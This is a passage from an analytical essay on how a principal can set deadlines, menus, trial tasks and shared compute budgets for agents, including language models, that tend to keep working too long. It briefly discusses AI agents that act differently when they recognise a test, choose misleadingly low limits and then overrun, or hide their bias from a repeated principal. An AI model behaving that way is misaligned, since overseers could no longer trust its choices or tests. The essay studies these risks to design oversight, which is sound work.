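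A gap is also harder to enforce than a deadline, because the principal has to keep an agent working when it wants to stop, and she may not want to. If an agent biased toward continuing asks to stop at two hours, another hour of work would be wasted. But if the agent expects her to let it stop, the gap won't deter it.

### Menus that reveal what the agent knows

A principal may also want to learn about the agent's information. Krähmer and Kovac (2016), in *Optimal sequential delegation*, study an agent that at first has information only about the distribution of the state and later learns the state itself. As in Tanner's model, the agent picks a delegation set and then an action within it. They find that it is worthwhile for the principal to ask for the early information only in some environments. Tanner reports that Krähmer and Kovac's best menus can contain gaps too.

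A research agent might learn early that its field has many quick failures and a few lasting successes. It would then value the freedom to stop at very different times more than an equally biased agent in a more predictable field would. If agents differ in both their bias and the variety of their projects, the principal can't infer bias from the choice alone, because either a lack of bias or varied projects could lead an agent to pick the gapped set.

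Menus do better when the agent chooses a test and the principal keeps the decision. *Delegating Experiments* (Wittbrodt and Yoder, 2025) uses the example of a drug regulator who can restrict which trials she accepts but can't pay the company or promise approval. The company always wants approval, has private information about whether the drug works, and bears a cost for running a trial. The paper proves that for any menu on which companies with different beliefs choose the same trial, there is a menu on which they choose differently and the regulator does at least as well.

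This result isn't obvious, because revealing a low opinion of the drug can hurt the company. In one of the paper's examples, the regulator approves only if the chance that the drug works is at least 2/3. A trial gives the right answer 90 per cent of the time, whether or not the drug works. If the average prior is 1/3 and the regulator can't tell companies apart, a pass raises her estimate to 9/11 and she approves. If she learns from the choice of trial that the company's own prior was only 1/8, the same pass raises her estimate to 9/16 and she rejects. Less confident companies may therefore refuse to take part, but the regulator gains more from what she learns than she loses from their refusal.

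The menu can separate companies because a trial has two error rates. A confident company cares most about passing if the drug works, and a doubtful one cares more about passing if it doesn't. More confident companies therefore choose trials with a larger difference between the pass rates for drugs that work and drugs that don't. A deadline can only be earlier or later, so it offers no such trade-off. Separating companies this way also means that every type except the most confident runs an inefficient trial, and that the regulator rejects too many good drugs.

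A principal could borrow this idea when an agent asks for more time. She would let the agent choose which intermediate result to produce, then decide on the extension after seeing the outcome. She needs to know that the agent wants to continue, but not how much. But the method reveals only the agent's belief about the project, and it depends on the agent wanting to avoid a demanding test.

### What payments would change

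If the principal could charge for a later deadline, she could screen agents even under quadratic loss. Tanner shows this for an unbiased agent and one with a shift below 1/2, if their alternatives to the job are poor enough. The biased agent gains more from a later deadline than the unbiased agent does, and the difference exceeds the principal's loss from extending it.

With the shifts of 0.1 and 0.4 and the common cap of 0.708, a small increase in the cap is worth 0.48 per unit to the more biased agent and 0.15 to the less biased one. The principal loses 0.075 per unit when the more biased agent gets the increase. If the principal charges 0.3 per unit, only the more biased agent buys, and the principal gains 0.225 per unit. This gain comes entirely from the payment, since the work itself ends at a worse point for the principal.

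Halac and colleagues use payments to screen for ability. Their principal offers two contracts with different termination dates. In one form of these contracts, the agent pays a fee at the start and receives a bonus that depends on when the project succeeds. The high-ability agent stops at the efficient time, but the low-ability agent usually stops too early. This distortion disappears if the principal can observe either ability or effort.

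Neither scheme carries over easily to a language model. If the agent pays from a budget that the principal gave it, she only gets her own money back. She could state a price in the prompt, but the smaller models in the experiment with a failing source kept searching even when the prompt included one.

### Whether a model's choice would reveal its persistence

Tanner's agent knows its shift when it picks a set, and the same shift governs what it does afterwards. A trained model might not know its shift, and its shift might change after it picks.

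The model's bias would first need to stay the same between choosing a limit and doing the work. The model chooses in a short prompt, but it decides whether to stop after many steps, with a long record of failures in view. To choose the right limit, Qwen3-Next, for example, would have to predict how strongly a record of dead ends will affect it. A choice made with a model's reasoning mode on may also be a poor guide to how it works with that mode off.

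Even a stable tendency to persist might not affect which limit an agent chooses. A model that keeps querying a source it has judged useless could sensibly pick a tight limit and still continue for as long as the system let it. The profit targets that Lee and colleagues' models set themselves also did not reliably predict when they would stop, since the models often raised those targets during play.

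In Barkan and colleagues' experiment, the models' stated confidence agreed with the contracts they accepted, which is some evidence in the other direction. But the models accepted or declined contracts before doing any work, at nearly the same time as they stated their confidence. The agreement supports the idea that a model can choose consistently with its stated beliefs, but it doesn't show that those choices predict how the model will behave several hours later.

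Training may also have shaped how an agent chooses a limit separately from how long it persists. If developers reward a model for requesting little computing time when a user asks how much it needs, and for finishing the work once it has started, it could learn to ask for little and persist for a long time. Tanner's agent has no reason to hide its bias, because the principal uses its choice only once and has committed herself to the menu. An AI agent may face the same principal many times, and if she tightens later limits for agents that reveal a strong bias, it has a reason to choose like an unbiased one. Tanner lists repeated dealings among his model's open questions.

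To test the link directly, researchers could offer an agent the menu in a fresh session, record its choice and then assign the limits at random. Random assignment would let them compare agents that had chosen differently but worked under the same limits. If each agent worked under the limits it had picked, they couldn't tell whether a short run came from its disposition or from the limits. Changing the order and wording of the options would show whether the choice was stable. The gains in Tanner's example are so small that a weak correlation wouldn't justify a menu.

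### Trial tasks

The principal can instead watch what the agent does on tasks where she knows the right stopping time. This doesn't require the agent to know its own bias or to reveal it by choosing a limit.

Tasks with poor prospects are the quickest way to detect a continuation bias. In the example with priors of 1/4 and 3/4, an unbiased agent drops the poorer project after 1.30 hours, while one with β = 20 continues. Both agents would still be working on the better project at 3.40 hours, so the principal could not tell them apart in a trial of that length. She still needs some promising tasks to detect agents that give up too easily.

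Real agents won't behave the same way every time. Suppose a strongly biased agent overruns on nine out of ten poor tasks and an unbiased one on two out of ten, and the principal initially considers the two equally likely. If the agent overruns on all three of three poor tasks, the odds that it is strongly biased are 91 to 1. If it overruns on only two, the odds are about 2.5 to 1, and she needs more trials. This calculation assumes the tasks are independent, so they should differ enough that a single quirk of the model doesn't determine all three results.

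When half of the agents are strongly biased, the best common deadline loses 3.6 per cent of the full-information value. If the principal knew each agent's bias, she would lose nothing with the unbiased agents and 5.8 per cent with the others, an average of 2.9 per cent. Trials that revealed each agent's bias exactly would therefore save her about 0.7 per cent of the value of each project. That would rarely cover the cost of testing someone hired for a single project. But one set of trials can cover every copy of a model, and over a thousand similar projects the saving would equal the value of about seven projects.

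That saving depends on the agent behaving in the trials as it does at work. A model may recognise a test from its neat instructions or the absence of earlier files, and stop sooner. The principal can reduce this risk by placing the trial tasks among real ones, with the same tools, kind of record and information about the budget. Making the trials long enough is harder. A trial of a few hours can't show how an agent will behave after a week of failures, and the longer each trial is, the fewer she can run.

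## Limits that hold for any bias up to a bound

A principal who can't run long or realistic trials may have no idea how likely a strong bias is, but she may be willing to assume that the bias stays below some bound. She can then look for the rule that minimizes her largest possible loss compared with acting on full information. Economists call this criterion minimax regret.

*Delegation without Priors* studies the one-decision model with squared losses, where the state x lies between 0 and 1, the principal wants the decision to equal x, and the agent wants x + b. At first the principal knows b but doesn't know how likely each state is. She can't calculate an average loss, so she judges each rule by the state in which it does worst. The paper's example is a firm entering a new market, where the local manager knows the conditions but may want to invest more than headquarters would.

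### Full freedom or a fixed action

If the principal has to pick one delegation set and b is at most 1/2, no delegation set gives her a better guarantee than letting the agent choose freely, which limits her loss to b². When b is larger, she gets the best guarantee by fixing the action at 1/2. That is never more than 1/2 away from the action she wants, so she loses at most 1/4.

No compromise improves on these guarantees. Suppose the agent's choice varies with the state. If the set of allowed actions includes one between b and 1 + b, that action is the agent's favourite in some state, and the principal loses b² there. If it includes no such action, then in some state the agent picks an action above 1 + b, which is even further from her ideal. For b up to 1/2, the cap of 1 − b, which is best when all states are equally likely, also has a worst-case loss of b². Under minimax regret, she therefore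 has no reason to prefer that cap to no cap.

### What a lottery adds

The principal can improve the guarantee by drawing the delegation set at random. With b = 1/2, suppose she fixes the action at 1/4 with probability 1/3 and otherwise lets the agent choose anything from 1/2 to 1. The fixed action does badly in high states and the interval in low ones. Her largest expected loss is 0.1875, which occurs in states 0, 1/2 and 1, compared with 0.25 for the best single set.

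The best random rule has three parts. A low default action is always available. The actions just above it are never available. Beyond this gap there may be an interval from which the agent can choose, and the principal draws both of its ends at random. The default is

a₀ = b(1 − ½e^(1 − 1/b)),

and the worst-case loss is a₀². The gap always extends at least to 2b − a₀. With b = 1/2 the default is 0.408, nothing between 0.408 and 0.592 is allowed, and the worst-case loss is 0.166.

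The gap keeps the agent at the default when the state is low. In state 0 the agent wants 0.5, which is halfway across the gap, so it gains nothing by crossing it. The odds of the lottery can be calculated from the paper's construction for b = 1/2. The agent can choose only the default in 46 per cent of cases. In another 43 per cent, it can also choose from an interval that starts between 0.592 and 1 and ends at 1. In the remaining 11 per cent, the only alternative to the default is a single action above 1, which is higher than the principal would ever want.

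Such an option can be useful because, with squared losses, the principal and the agent care only about the average action and its variance, and both dislike variance. The principal can't charge the agent money for a higher average action, but she can make it accept more variance in exchange. That discourages the agent from acting as if the state were high when it is low.

The lottery helps most when b is around 1/2. With b = 1/4, it lowers the worst-case loss only from 0.0625 to 0.0594, and for smaller shifts the gain almost disappears.

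### When only the largest bias is known

*Delegation without Priors* then lets the shift take any value from 0 to b. The principal knows only the bound, and the shift may depend on the state in any way. The rule designed for a known shift of b is still optimal, and its worst-case loss is still a₀².

No rule can do better, because the shift might always equal b. The other half of the proof shows that a smaller upward bias never hurts the principal under a fixed delegation set. Take an agent with a smaller shift c, which picks action y₁, and one with shift b, which picks y₂ from the same set in the same state. The more biased agent never picks the lower action, so y₂ ≥ y₁. The less biased agent could have picked y₂ and didn't, so

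(y₁ − x − c)² ≤ (y₂ − x − c)².

Multiplying out gives

(y₂ − x)² − (y₁ − x)² ≥ 2c(y₂ − y₁) ≥ 0,

so the principal loses at least as much from y₂ as from y₁. In words, an agent that wants more than she does has turned down the higher action, so she would turn it down too. This is true of every delegation set, with or without gaps, and therefore of any lottery over sets.

The principal therefore doesn't need to know whether bias and promise are correlated. In the earlier example with one deadline for all agents, whether they were correlated changed the best deadline from 2.40 to 3.50 hours. The paper also proves that asking the agent about its bias would not improve the guarantee, even if the agent knows its bias exactly. Tanner's menus can lower the average loss across agents with different biases, but they don't help a principal who cares only about the worst case.

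### What carries over to a stopping deadline

The argument about smaller biases also applies to Guo's project model, without assuming squared losses. Suppose the agent values success β times as highly as the principal does, where β is never below 1. The principal would then decline any longer run that the agent declines, so the largest β is the worst for her, whatever running times she allows.

If a principal knows how common each prior is, she should therefore set the deadline that would be best if every agent had the largest possible bias. In the example with priors spread evenly between 0.1 and 0.9, a bound of 3 on β gives a deadline of 2.94 hours, compared with 3.33 hours if she thought β was equally likely to be 1 or 3.

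If she doesn't know which priors are common, she again has to choose between full freedom and a fixed action. Suppose β is at most 2 and the prior could be anything from 0.1 to 0.9. Without a deadline, her largest loss is on the least promising project, where the agent works 42 minutes too long and she loses 0.016 in units of the safe return. The agent stops that project by itself after 54 minutes, so only a shorter deadline could reduce this loss, but she would then lose at least 0.30 on the most promising project. A deadline therefore can't improve on full freedom, although any deadline of about three hours or more does equally well.

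With β up to 20, her largest loss without a deadline is 0.151. A deadline of 2.0 hours cuts it to 0.076. The most biased agents all work until that deadline, whatever their prior, so it affects them just as a fixed running time would. The solution switches from one to the other when the bound on β is about 6.

For projects, it also matters that the criterion is regret rather than payoff. In the one-decision model both criteria give the same rule, because full information always brings the loss to zero. But some projects are worth far more than others, so a principal who maximised her worst-case payoff would consider only the least promising project and stop all work after 12 minutes.

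The formula for a₀ doesn't carry over, because it depends on squared losses. The gap would also be as hard to enforce on a project as the gaps in Tanner's menus. But *Delegation without Priors* describes a two-stage version that looks more like an ordinary request for more time. The principal announces the smallest extension she might grant, the agent decides whether to ask for it, and she uses a lottery to decide whether to approve. She has to announce the minimum first, because otherwise the agent would have to judge all the possible extensions together.

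### Why a gap can backfire

Alonso, Gan and Hu (2026), in *Robust Delegation*, find instead that when the action is a single number, an interval without gaps is always optimal. They also find that not knowing the agent's preferences can justify giving it more freedom, including access to actions that the principal would not want in any state.

The two papers assume that the principal is ignorant of different things. In *Delegation without Priors*, she doesn't know which states are common, but she knows that the agent prefers whichever of two actions is closer to its favourite. In slides for a talk on their work, Alonso, Gan and Hu (2025) assume that she has a probability distribution over states and knows the agent's favourite action in each one, or at least a range that contains it, but doesn't know what the agent would choose if she ruled out its favourite.

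That makes a gap risky. If the agent's favourite lies inside the gap, the agent may go to either edge, and the principal has to prepare for the worse one. Filling the gap would let the agent take its favourite, which is at least as good for the principal as the worse edge because it lies between the two. With b = 1/2, an agent in state 0 that disliked falling short more than overshooting would choose 0.592 over 0.408 if both were allowed, raising the principal's loss from 0.166 to 0.35.

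An agent with a continuation bias may well have lopsided preferences of this kind, finding it worse to stop early than to run late, but nobody has measured how language models rank running times other than their favourite. For these agents, a plain deadline is a safer choice than one with a gap. *Random Cap* notes that Alonso and colleagues compare only sets that the principal fixes in advance, so their result doesn't rule out lotteries.

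Decisions with more than one dimension provide the case for giving the agent more freedom. In one example, the state is a point in a disk of radius 1. The agent wants the action to match the state, and the principal wants an action in the same direction but closer to the centre. Suppose she wants 60 per cent of the agent's distance and all points are equally likely. If she knows how the agent ranks its options, she should limit the action to a disk of radius 0.43. If she doesn't, she should impose no limit, even though she never wants an action more than 0.6 from the centre. An agent that can't go as far as it wants might go in another direction, which could be worse for her than the extra distance. If she wants less than half the agent's distance, she should fix the action at the centre.

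An agent controls more than its running time. If the principal shortens the deadline, the agent might run more searches in parallel or skip checks on its results, and she may not know which. Alonso and colleagues prove that she should impose no limits if the parties agree on enough other dimensions. With squared losses, the proof requires more than 12 dimensions of agreement for each dimension of conflict. A principal can also cap the computing budget along with the time.

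### When the principal knows the average project

*Random Cap* gives the principal one more fact, the average state. In its version of the model, the agent's favourite action lies between 0 and 1, the principal wants an action lower by b, and she knows the average favourite μ, which is above b. The best rule is then a cap drawn at random and shown to the agent, with no default and no gap. For a cap z from μ − b up to 1 − b, the probability that the drawn cap is at most z is

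½e^((z + b − 1)/b),

and the remaining probability of 1/2 falls on 1 − b itself. With μ = 1/2 and b = 1/4, the cap is 0.75 half of the time and 0.25 in 7 per cent of cases, and otherwise it falls in between. The principal's expected loss is never more than 0.054. The best fixed cap guarantees only 0.0625, which is no better than full freedom. A larger bias lowers the caps and makes them vary more.

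She can leave the agent free in the lowest states because she knows the average state. She loses 0.0625 in those states, but they can't be common unless high states are common too, and in the highest state she loses only 0.037. Without knowing the average, she has to guard against every state being low, so the other rule needs a default.

If the principal knew how likely every state was, a random cap would give her the average of what the fixed caps give, so the best fixed cap would do at least as well. The lottery therefore protects her against uncertainty about the projects, not about the bias. It works only if she draws the cap after the project is settled, because an agent that learned its deadline first could pick the project for which that deadline is worst. A principal with many projects may be able to hedge without lotteries by linking the limits on different projects.

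### An adviser that may report anything

A principal can also decide for herself when to stop and treat the agent's opinion of the project as advice. Dworczak and Smolin (2026), in *Robust Trust*, study an adviser that is truthful with a known probability and may otherwise send any message. The person taking the advice has some information of her own and wants to maximize her worst-case payoff. Her best rule uses a trust region, a set of beliefs she is willing to adopt on the adviser's word. If taking the advice at face value would give her a belief inside the region, she acts on that belief. If it would give her a more extreme belief, she acts as though her belief were at the region's edge.

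In the earlier project example, the prior is 1/4 or 3/4 with equal probability, and the agent knows which and reports it to the principal. Suppose the agent is truthful with probability 0.9. An untruthful agent does the most damage by always reporting the opposite, so after a favourable report the principal should act on a prior of 0.9 × 0.75 + 0.1 × 0.25, or 0.70. She runs the project for 3.25 hours instead of 3.50. After an unfavourable report she acts on a prior of 0.30 and runs it for 1.55 hours instead of 1.30. This guarantees her 98 per cent of the full-information value, compared with 94 per cent if she ignores the agent. If the agent is truthful with probability 0.5 or less, its reports are worth nothing to her. Dworczak and Smolin derive thresholds of this kind for the general case.

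An agent whose only fault is a continuation bias would never call a good project poor. If the principal is sure of this, she can believe unfavourable reports and stop at 1.30 hours. After a favourable report she would allow 3.27 hours, the same deadline as for an agent with a 10 per cent chance of strong bias. Knowing the direction of the bias is therefore useful even when she knows nothing about its size.

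The conference abstract of *Robust Trust* adds that the principal gains nothing by committing to her rule in advance. This makes her rule easier to use than Tanner's menus, which work only if the agent believes that the principal will keep her promise.

### When the bound is wrong

A language model's bias is hard to bound because most experiments end before the agent would have stopped. A bound that holds for one version of a model may not hold for the next.

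*Robust Robustness* (Ball and Kattwinkel, 2024) shows that several well-known worst-case guarantees collapse when the truth lies slightly outside the possibilities the designer allowed for. In one example, an agent proposes a project and the principal decides whether to accept it. Suppose she assumes that every available project is worth between 1/2 and 1 to the agent and between 0 and 1 to her. The best rule accepts any project worth at least 2/3 to her, and accepts any other with a probability of 1/2 divided by the project's value to the agent. This limits her regret to 1/3.

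Suppose the agent has two projects. The first is worth 1/2 to the agent and 1 to the principal, and the second is worth 1 to the agent and nothing to the principal. Proposing either one gives the agent an expected 1/2, and the guarantee relies on the assumption that the agent then proposes the one the principal prefers. If the first project is worth even slightly less than 1/2 to the agent, the agent proposes the second, and the principal's regret rises to 1.

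Ball and Kattwinkel prove that a guarantee can't collapse like this if the payoff changes continuously with whatever the designer doesn't know. A deadline meets this condition, since a slightly larger β makes the agent stop only slightly later. For the 3.50-hour deadline, designed for β up to 2 and priors from 0.1 to 0.9, the largest loss on any project is 0.016 if the bound is right and 0.036 if β is actually 3. The loss can't exceed 0.170 however large β is, because the deadline still ends the work. With the 2.40-hour deadline for β of 9 or more, the most biased agents already work until the deadline, so a larger bias would have no effect.

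A fixed gap fails the test because a slight increase in bias can make an agent jump from the lower edge to the upper one. The rule in *Delegation without Priors* avoids this by spreading the lower end of the interval so finely that a slight increase affects only a few of the possible draws. Its guarantee still weakens quickly when the true shift exceeds the one it was designed for. If the principal designs the rule for a shift of 0.5 and the true shift is 0.6, her worst-case loss rises from 0.166 to 0.254, slightly above the worst-case loss from fixing the action at 1/2.

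The assumption that the bias is never downward may be a greater problem. The proof that a smaller bias can't increase the principal's loss relies on c not being negative. Under the random rule for b = 1/2, an agent with a shift of −1/2 takes the default of 0.408 even when the principal wants 1, and she loses 0.35. The result for a single delegation set still holds. If the shift can be anything from −b to b, the principal's loss is at most b² when the agent has full freedom within the range from 0 to 1, and at most 1/4 when the action is fixed.

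For a project, fixing the action means setting a minimum running time as well as a maximum. If the principal can't enforce a minimum, early stopping may determine the worst case by itself. In the example with two priors, she loses about three times as much with an agent that has β = 1/20 as with one that has β = 20 and no deadline. If she considers both agents possible, the deadline hardly affects her worst case, so minimax regret gives her little help in choosing a deadline. Since language models have both stopped too early and continued too long, she should check for early stopping before she relies on a worst-case deadline.

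### The cost of preparing for the worst

Even when the bound is right, a worst-case rule may cut off good projects to guard against an agent that the principal is unlikely to have. Fudenberg and Liang (2025), in *Friend or Foe*, suggest a way to see what the principal loses by being this cautious. They study a designer who decides which facts about patients to show to an AI system that recommends treatment and may be trying to help or to harm. They work out both the best and worst payoffs of each choice, and discard a choice if another does better on both.

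In the opening example, 40 per cent of patients need the treatment. Each correct treatment is worth 1 and each mistaken one is worth −1. If the designer shows the system a fact that splits the patients into groups of 40 and 60 per cent, the result can be anything from 0.4, when the system treats exactly the right patients, to −0.6, when it treats the whole wrong group. Showing it nothing gives 0 for certain. As a middle option, the designer can show it a fact that singles out only a small group, so that it can do little harm outside that group.

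The same comparison works for deadlines. The table uses the example with two equally likely priors and shows what the principal loses, as a share of the full-information value, if the agent is unbiased and if it has β = 20.

| Deadline (hours) | Loss if the agent is unbiased | Loss if β = 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 2.40 | 2.3% | 5.8% |
| 2.73 | 0.9% | 6.3% |
| 3.27 | 0.1% | 8.6% |
| 3.50 | 0% | 9.9% |
| None | 0% | 18.8% |

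The worst-case deadline is 2.40 hours. Extending it to 2.73 hours makes the principal's result half a percentage point worse if the agent is strongly biased and 1.3 points better if it isn't. She should keep the 2.40-hour deadline only if she puts the chance of the strong bias above about 72 per cent. Having no deadline is never better than a 3.50-hour deadline, whatever she believes about the agent.

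## Shared budgets across many projects

So far each deadline has applied to one project, and the best deadline has depended on how biased the agent might be. A principal with several projects can instead limit their total running time. If she allows 15 hours for three projects, an agent that wants more time on all of them has to take each extra hour for one project from another. A grading curve similarly limits a lenient teacher, who would like to give everyone an A but has to decide which students get the few available.

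In *Aligned Delegation*, Frankel (2014) works out when this succeeds. In his model, a principal delegates many decisions to one agent. She knows how likely each state of the world is but little about the agent's preferences, and she judges a rule by her average payoff with the worst agent she could have. Under the best rules, every type of agent acts as if it shared the principal's preferences, a property Frankel calls aligned delegation.

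### How a common bias cancels

Suppose project i should run for xᵢ hours and the agent would like it to run k hours longer, with the same k for every project. Each party loses the square of the distance between the actual time yᵢ and its own ideal. Expanding the agent's loss gives

Σ(yᵢ − xᵢ − k)² = Σ(yᵢ − xᵢ)² − 2k·Σyᵢ + a constant.

The first sum on the right is the principal's loss, and the second depends only on the total. Once she fixes the total, the agent can reduce its own loss only by reducing hers. This is true for any k, so she doesn't need to know its size or even its sign.

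If the shift differs between projects, write kᵢ for the shift on project i and k̄ for the average. With the correct total, the agent chooses

yᵢ = xᵢ + kᵢ − k̄,

and the principal loses Σ(kᵢ − k̄)². Without a budget she would lose Σkᵢ². The table shows both cases for three projects that should run for 2, 5 and 8 hours.

| Agent's shifts | Hours without a budget | Loss | Hours with a budget of 15 | Loss |
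|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 3, 3 | 5, 8, 11 | 27 | 2, 5, 8 | 0 |
| 0, 0, 6 | 2, 5, 14 | 36 | 0, 3, 12 | 24 |
| −1, 0, 1 | 1, 5, 9 | 2 | 1, 5, 9 | 2 |

A shared budget removes the average bias but not the differences in bias between projects. It can also let bias on one project harm others. In the second row, the first two projects would run for exactly the right time without a budget. With one, the agent moves two hours from each to the third, and the first project never starts.

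A ceiling on the total is enough if the agent would otherwise use more than 15 hours. An agent with a shift of −1 on every project would use only 12, and the principal would have to make it use the other three, which is as hard to enforce as a minimum running time.

### Which preferences each rule can handle

The working-paper version, *Aligned Delegation* (Frankel, 2011), describes several rules of this kind. The table gives them in terms of running times. A project's state is whatever the agent knows about how long the project should run.

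| Rule | What the principal fixes | Preferences that make every type act as she would | Arrival of projects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ranking | A list of times, which she matches to the agent's ranking | Both parties gain more from extra time in higher states | All at once |
| Sequential quota | A list of times, each of which the agent uses once | Squared loss, with an ideal time that rises with the state | One at a time |
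| Budget | The total | Squared loss, with a constant shift | Either |
| Two-moment rule | The total and the total of the squares | Squared loss, with an ideal time equal to a multiple of the state plus a constant | Either |

A ranking works only if all the projects are known at once. Two parties who would put any set of known projects in the same order may still disagree about whether a middling project deserves more time than the next one, which is still unknown.

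A ranking works with more kinds of bias than a budget does, but the principal has to know more about the projects. With a list of 2, 5 and 8 hours, the agent with shifts of 0, 0 and 6 gives every project the right time, because its bias doesn't change their order. But if the projects should run for 4, 5 and 6 hours, the agent still has to use the times on the list. With a budget of 15 hours, any agent that has the same shift on every project would choose 4, 5 and 6.

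The two-moment rule suits the slow updater, whose over-run is proportional to the correct time. An agent that updates at 80 per cent of the correct speed wants to spend 2.5, 6.25 and 10 hours on three projects. Under a total budget of 15 hours, it spends 1.25, 5 and 8.75, which reduces the principal's loss from 5.8 to 1.1. If she also requires the squares of the hours to add up to 93, it chooses 2, 5 and 8, which are the correct times.

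Projects may also differ in importance. If both parties care twice as much about the third project, its hours should count double against the budget. With an unweighted total of 15 hours, an agent with a common shift of 3 would choose 1.4, 4.4 and 9.2 hours for the three projects.

Frankel's proof that no other rule has a better worst case assumes that the bias could be arbitrarily large. An agent with an enormous bias cares only about the total, so if it had any freedom over the total, it would choose the same one whatever the projects were like. If the principal knows that the bias is small, separate limits may serve her better.

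### Budgets for deadlines and budgets for hours

The cancellation is only partial with the payoffs in Guo's model instead of squared loss. For two projects with priors of 0.5 and 0.9, and the same numbers as before, the principal would stop at 2.40 and 4.60 hours. If she requires the two deadlines to add up to 7 hours, an agent with β = 2 chooses 2.80 and 4.20. It moves 24 minutes to the less promising project, where more of the extra time would be wasted, because it gives less weight to waste than she does. The budget still removes about 60 per cent of her loss.

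The cancellation becomes exact if the principal fixes the expected number of hours the projects use, discounted like the payoffs, instead of the sum of their deadlines. The principal and agent in Guo's model differ only in how they weigh successes against hours, so once the hours are fixed, both want the most valuable successes those hours can produce. This holds even if the projects have different success rates, which would make an agent with a single β over-run by a different amount on each.

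A budget for computing time is closer to this second kind, since it counts what the projects use. Actual use will be near the average if there are many independent projects. But the agent still has to give successes on different projects the same relative values as the principal does, and to judge their chances correctly. If it overrates one kind of project, it will shift computing time to it.

### When the bias varies between tasks

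A shared budget doesn't correct for differences in bias between projects, which could be large because language models persist too long in some settings and give up too early in others. Adding more projects doesn't average these differences out. Suppose an agent has no bias on three projects and a shift of 6 on three others. Under one shared budget, each project in the first group gets three hours too few and each in the second gets three too many, for a total loss of 54. With a separate budget for each group, the loss is zero. To group the projects, the principal needs to know which ones have similar biases, but not how large those biases are.

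She could also limit each project to 10 hours. With a total budget of 15 hours, the agent with shifts of 0, 0 and 6 then chooses 1, 4 and 10, and the loss falls from 24 to 6. An agent with a common shift still chooses 2, 5 and 8. The limit wouldn't help if the agent wanted the six extra hours on the first project, because it would then choose 6, 3 and 6, all under the limit.

*Selecting Applicants* (Frankel, 2019) studies a similar problem in hiring. A firm fixes the number of people to hire, but the manager who interviews them has personal favourites, so the two can still disagree about whom to choose. The firm sees applicants' test scores but not what the manager learns in interviews. When quality, signals and biases are all normally distributed, the firm's best rule is to let the manager hire any group with a high enough average score. The required average is higher if the manager is more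 biased or learns less from interviews. A principal who can easily score projects before they start could place a similar condition on how the agent divides its hours among them. However, she would again need some idea of the agent's bias to set the required average.

### Setting the total

If the total budget is wrong by e hours, an agent whose bias shifts every project by the same amount spreads the error evenly over its N projects, and the principal loses e²/N. For example, if the budget for three projects is 18 hours when it should be 15, the agent chooses 3, 6 and 9 hours, which is one hour too many on each, and the principal loses 3.

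She will usually get the total somewhat wrong, because only the agent knows the ideal times. If these times vary independently with variance σ², the error in the total has variance Nσ². Her average loss is then σ² across all N projects, or σ²/N per project. With a standard deviation of three hours, the loss per project is 3 with three projects and 0.09 with a hundred. If she instead gave every project the average time, she would lose an average of 9 per project.

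Each extra budget adds σ² to the overall loss. Splitting the six projects into two groups would therefore add 9 to her loss on average, much less than the 54 it removes.

Having many projects doesn't correct a mistaken average. If a shared budget allows five hours per project and they should average six, it falls short by an average of one hour per project, however many projects there are.

Suppose the bias is known and ideal times are independent and uniform between 0 and 1. Frankel calculates that a budget shared across N projects then loses 1/(12N) per project, assuming that no limit on individual actions constrains the agent. If the shift is 0.1, separate caps of 0.9 lose 0.0087 per project, so a budget is better only with ten or more projects. If the shift is 0.25, a budget matches separate caps with only two projects.

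*Quota Mechanisms* (Ball and Kattwinkel, 2023) calculates how much can go wrong when a quota covers a limited number of decisions or is based on a poor estimate. In one example, a manager decides which of an employee's projects get extra computing power. Suppose the employee has ten projects and the quota is five. If seven projects deserve the extra computing power, two of them go without it, and if only three do, two others get it unnecessarily.

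With more than two options, one mismatch between a quota and what the projects deserve can cause several errors. Suppose the quota requires one short, one medium and one long run, but one project deserves a medium run and two deserve long ones. Giving the short run to a project that deserves a long one would misassign only that project. But an agent with squared loss prefers two small errors to one large one, so it gives the short run to the project that deserves a medium run, and the medium run to one that deserves a long run. Ball and Kattwinkel call this a cascade of lies and work out how far it can spread.

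Ball and Kattwinkel show that if a doctor prescribes one of three drugs to each of 200 patients under a quota, the expected share of patients who get the wrong drug is at most 10 per cent. If the doctor has very many patients and the quota underestimates the need for one drug by one percentage point, fewer than 2 per cent get the wrong one. No other rule without payments has a better guarantee. These figures count wrong decisions, not the harm they do, and they assume that the agent wouldn't gain by swapping the right decisions among different kinds of case. An earlier version of the paper, *Linking Mechanisms* (Ball and Kattwinkel, 2023), emphasises that a designer needs precise knowledge of the environment to set the correct quota.

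### When a shared budget gains nothing

*Prior-Free Delegation* considers a principal who knows the agent's bias but not how likely the different states are or how they are related across projects. It finds that she can do no better than to set limits for each project separately if she wants the best worst-case guarantee.

In the worst case, all the projects deserve the same amount of time, so the principal learns nothing from how the agent divides the budget. Suppose three projects should each run for the same time, either 2, 5 or 8 hours, and the agent has a shift of 1. With a budget of 15 hours, the agent gives each project 5 hours in every case, and the principal loses 27, 0 or 27 respectively. If she instead limits each project to 8 hours, the agent runs each one for 3, 6 or 8 hours, and she loses 3, 3 or 0.

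The result holds only if the agent's bias poses essentially the same problem on every project. If the bias is a constant shift on each project, the shifts must be equal in size but may have opposite signs. If their sizes differ, linking the projects might still help.

Frankel's principal knows the distribution of states but not the agent's bias, and the reverse is true in *Prior-Free Delegation*. Whether linking helps depends on what the principal knows about the projects. It can help even when the bias is known. *Prior-Free Delegation* cites later work by Frankel in which a principal who faces a constant bias gains from capping a weighted sum of the actions, provided that the states are independent and normally distributed. If the principal knows neither the distribution nor any bound on the bias, a shared budget can't guarantee her more than a fixed time for each project would, because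 the projects may all be alike and the agent may care only about the total.

Many real cases lie between independent projects and identical ones. If every pair of ideal times has correlation ρ, a budget loses

σ²·(ρ + (1 − ρ)/N)

per project. She can estimate ρ from earlier batches for which she has since worked out the ideal times. With 25 independent projects and a standard deviation of three hours, the batch average should vary with a standard deviation of 0.6 hours. If it actually varies by 2 hours, the correlation is about 0.42, and the budget loses 4 per project instead of 0.36.

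Runs of one model on related problems could easily be this correlated. Ten attempts at neighbouring conjectures may all depend on the same missing lemma, and a broken tool may delay every run that uses it. Sharing a budget across unrelated projects is safer, but the bias toward continuing may then vary more from project to project.

### Many runs of one model

When projects arrive one after another, the agent has to divide the budget before it knows what comes next. Suppose it has 15 hours for three projects and expects each to deserve five, but they turn out to deserve 2, 5 and 8, in that order. When the first arrives, the agent expects to need 12 hours in total and spreads the other three evenly across the projects, so it gives the first project three hours. By the same reasoning it gives the second six, which leaves six for the third. The principal loses 6, but would have lost nothing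 if the agent had seen all three projects at the start.

The table shows what share of the gain from full information a budget captures, with gains measured against giving every project the average time. Frankel reports the figures for two and three projects, and the other figures extend his calculation.

| Number of projects | All visible at the start | One at a time |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 25% |
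| 3 | 67% | 39% |
| 10 | 90% | 71% |
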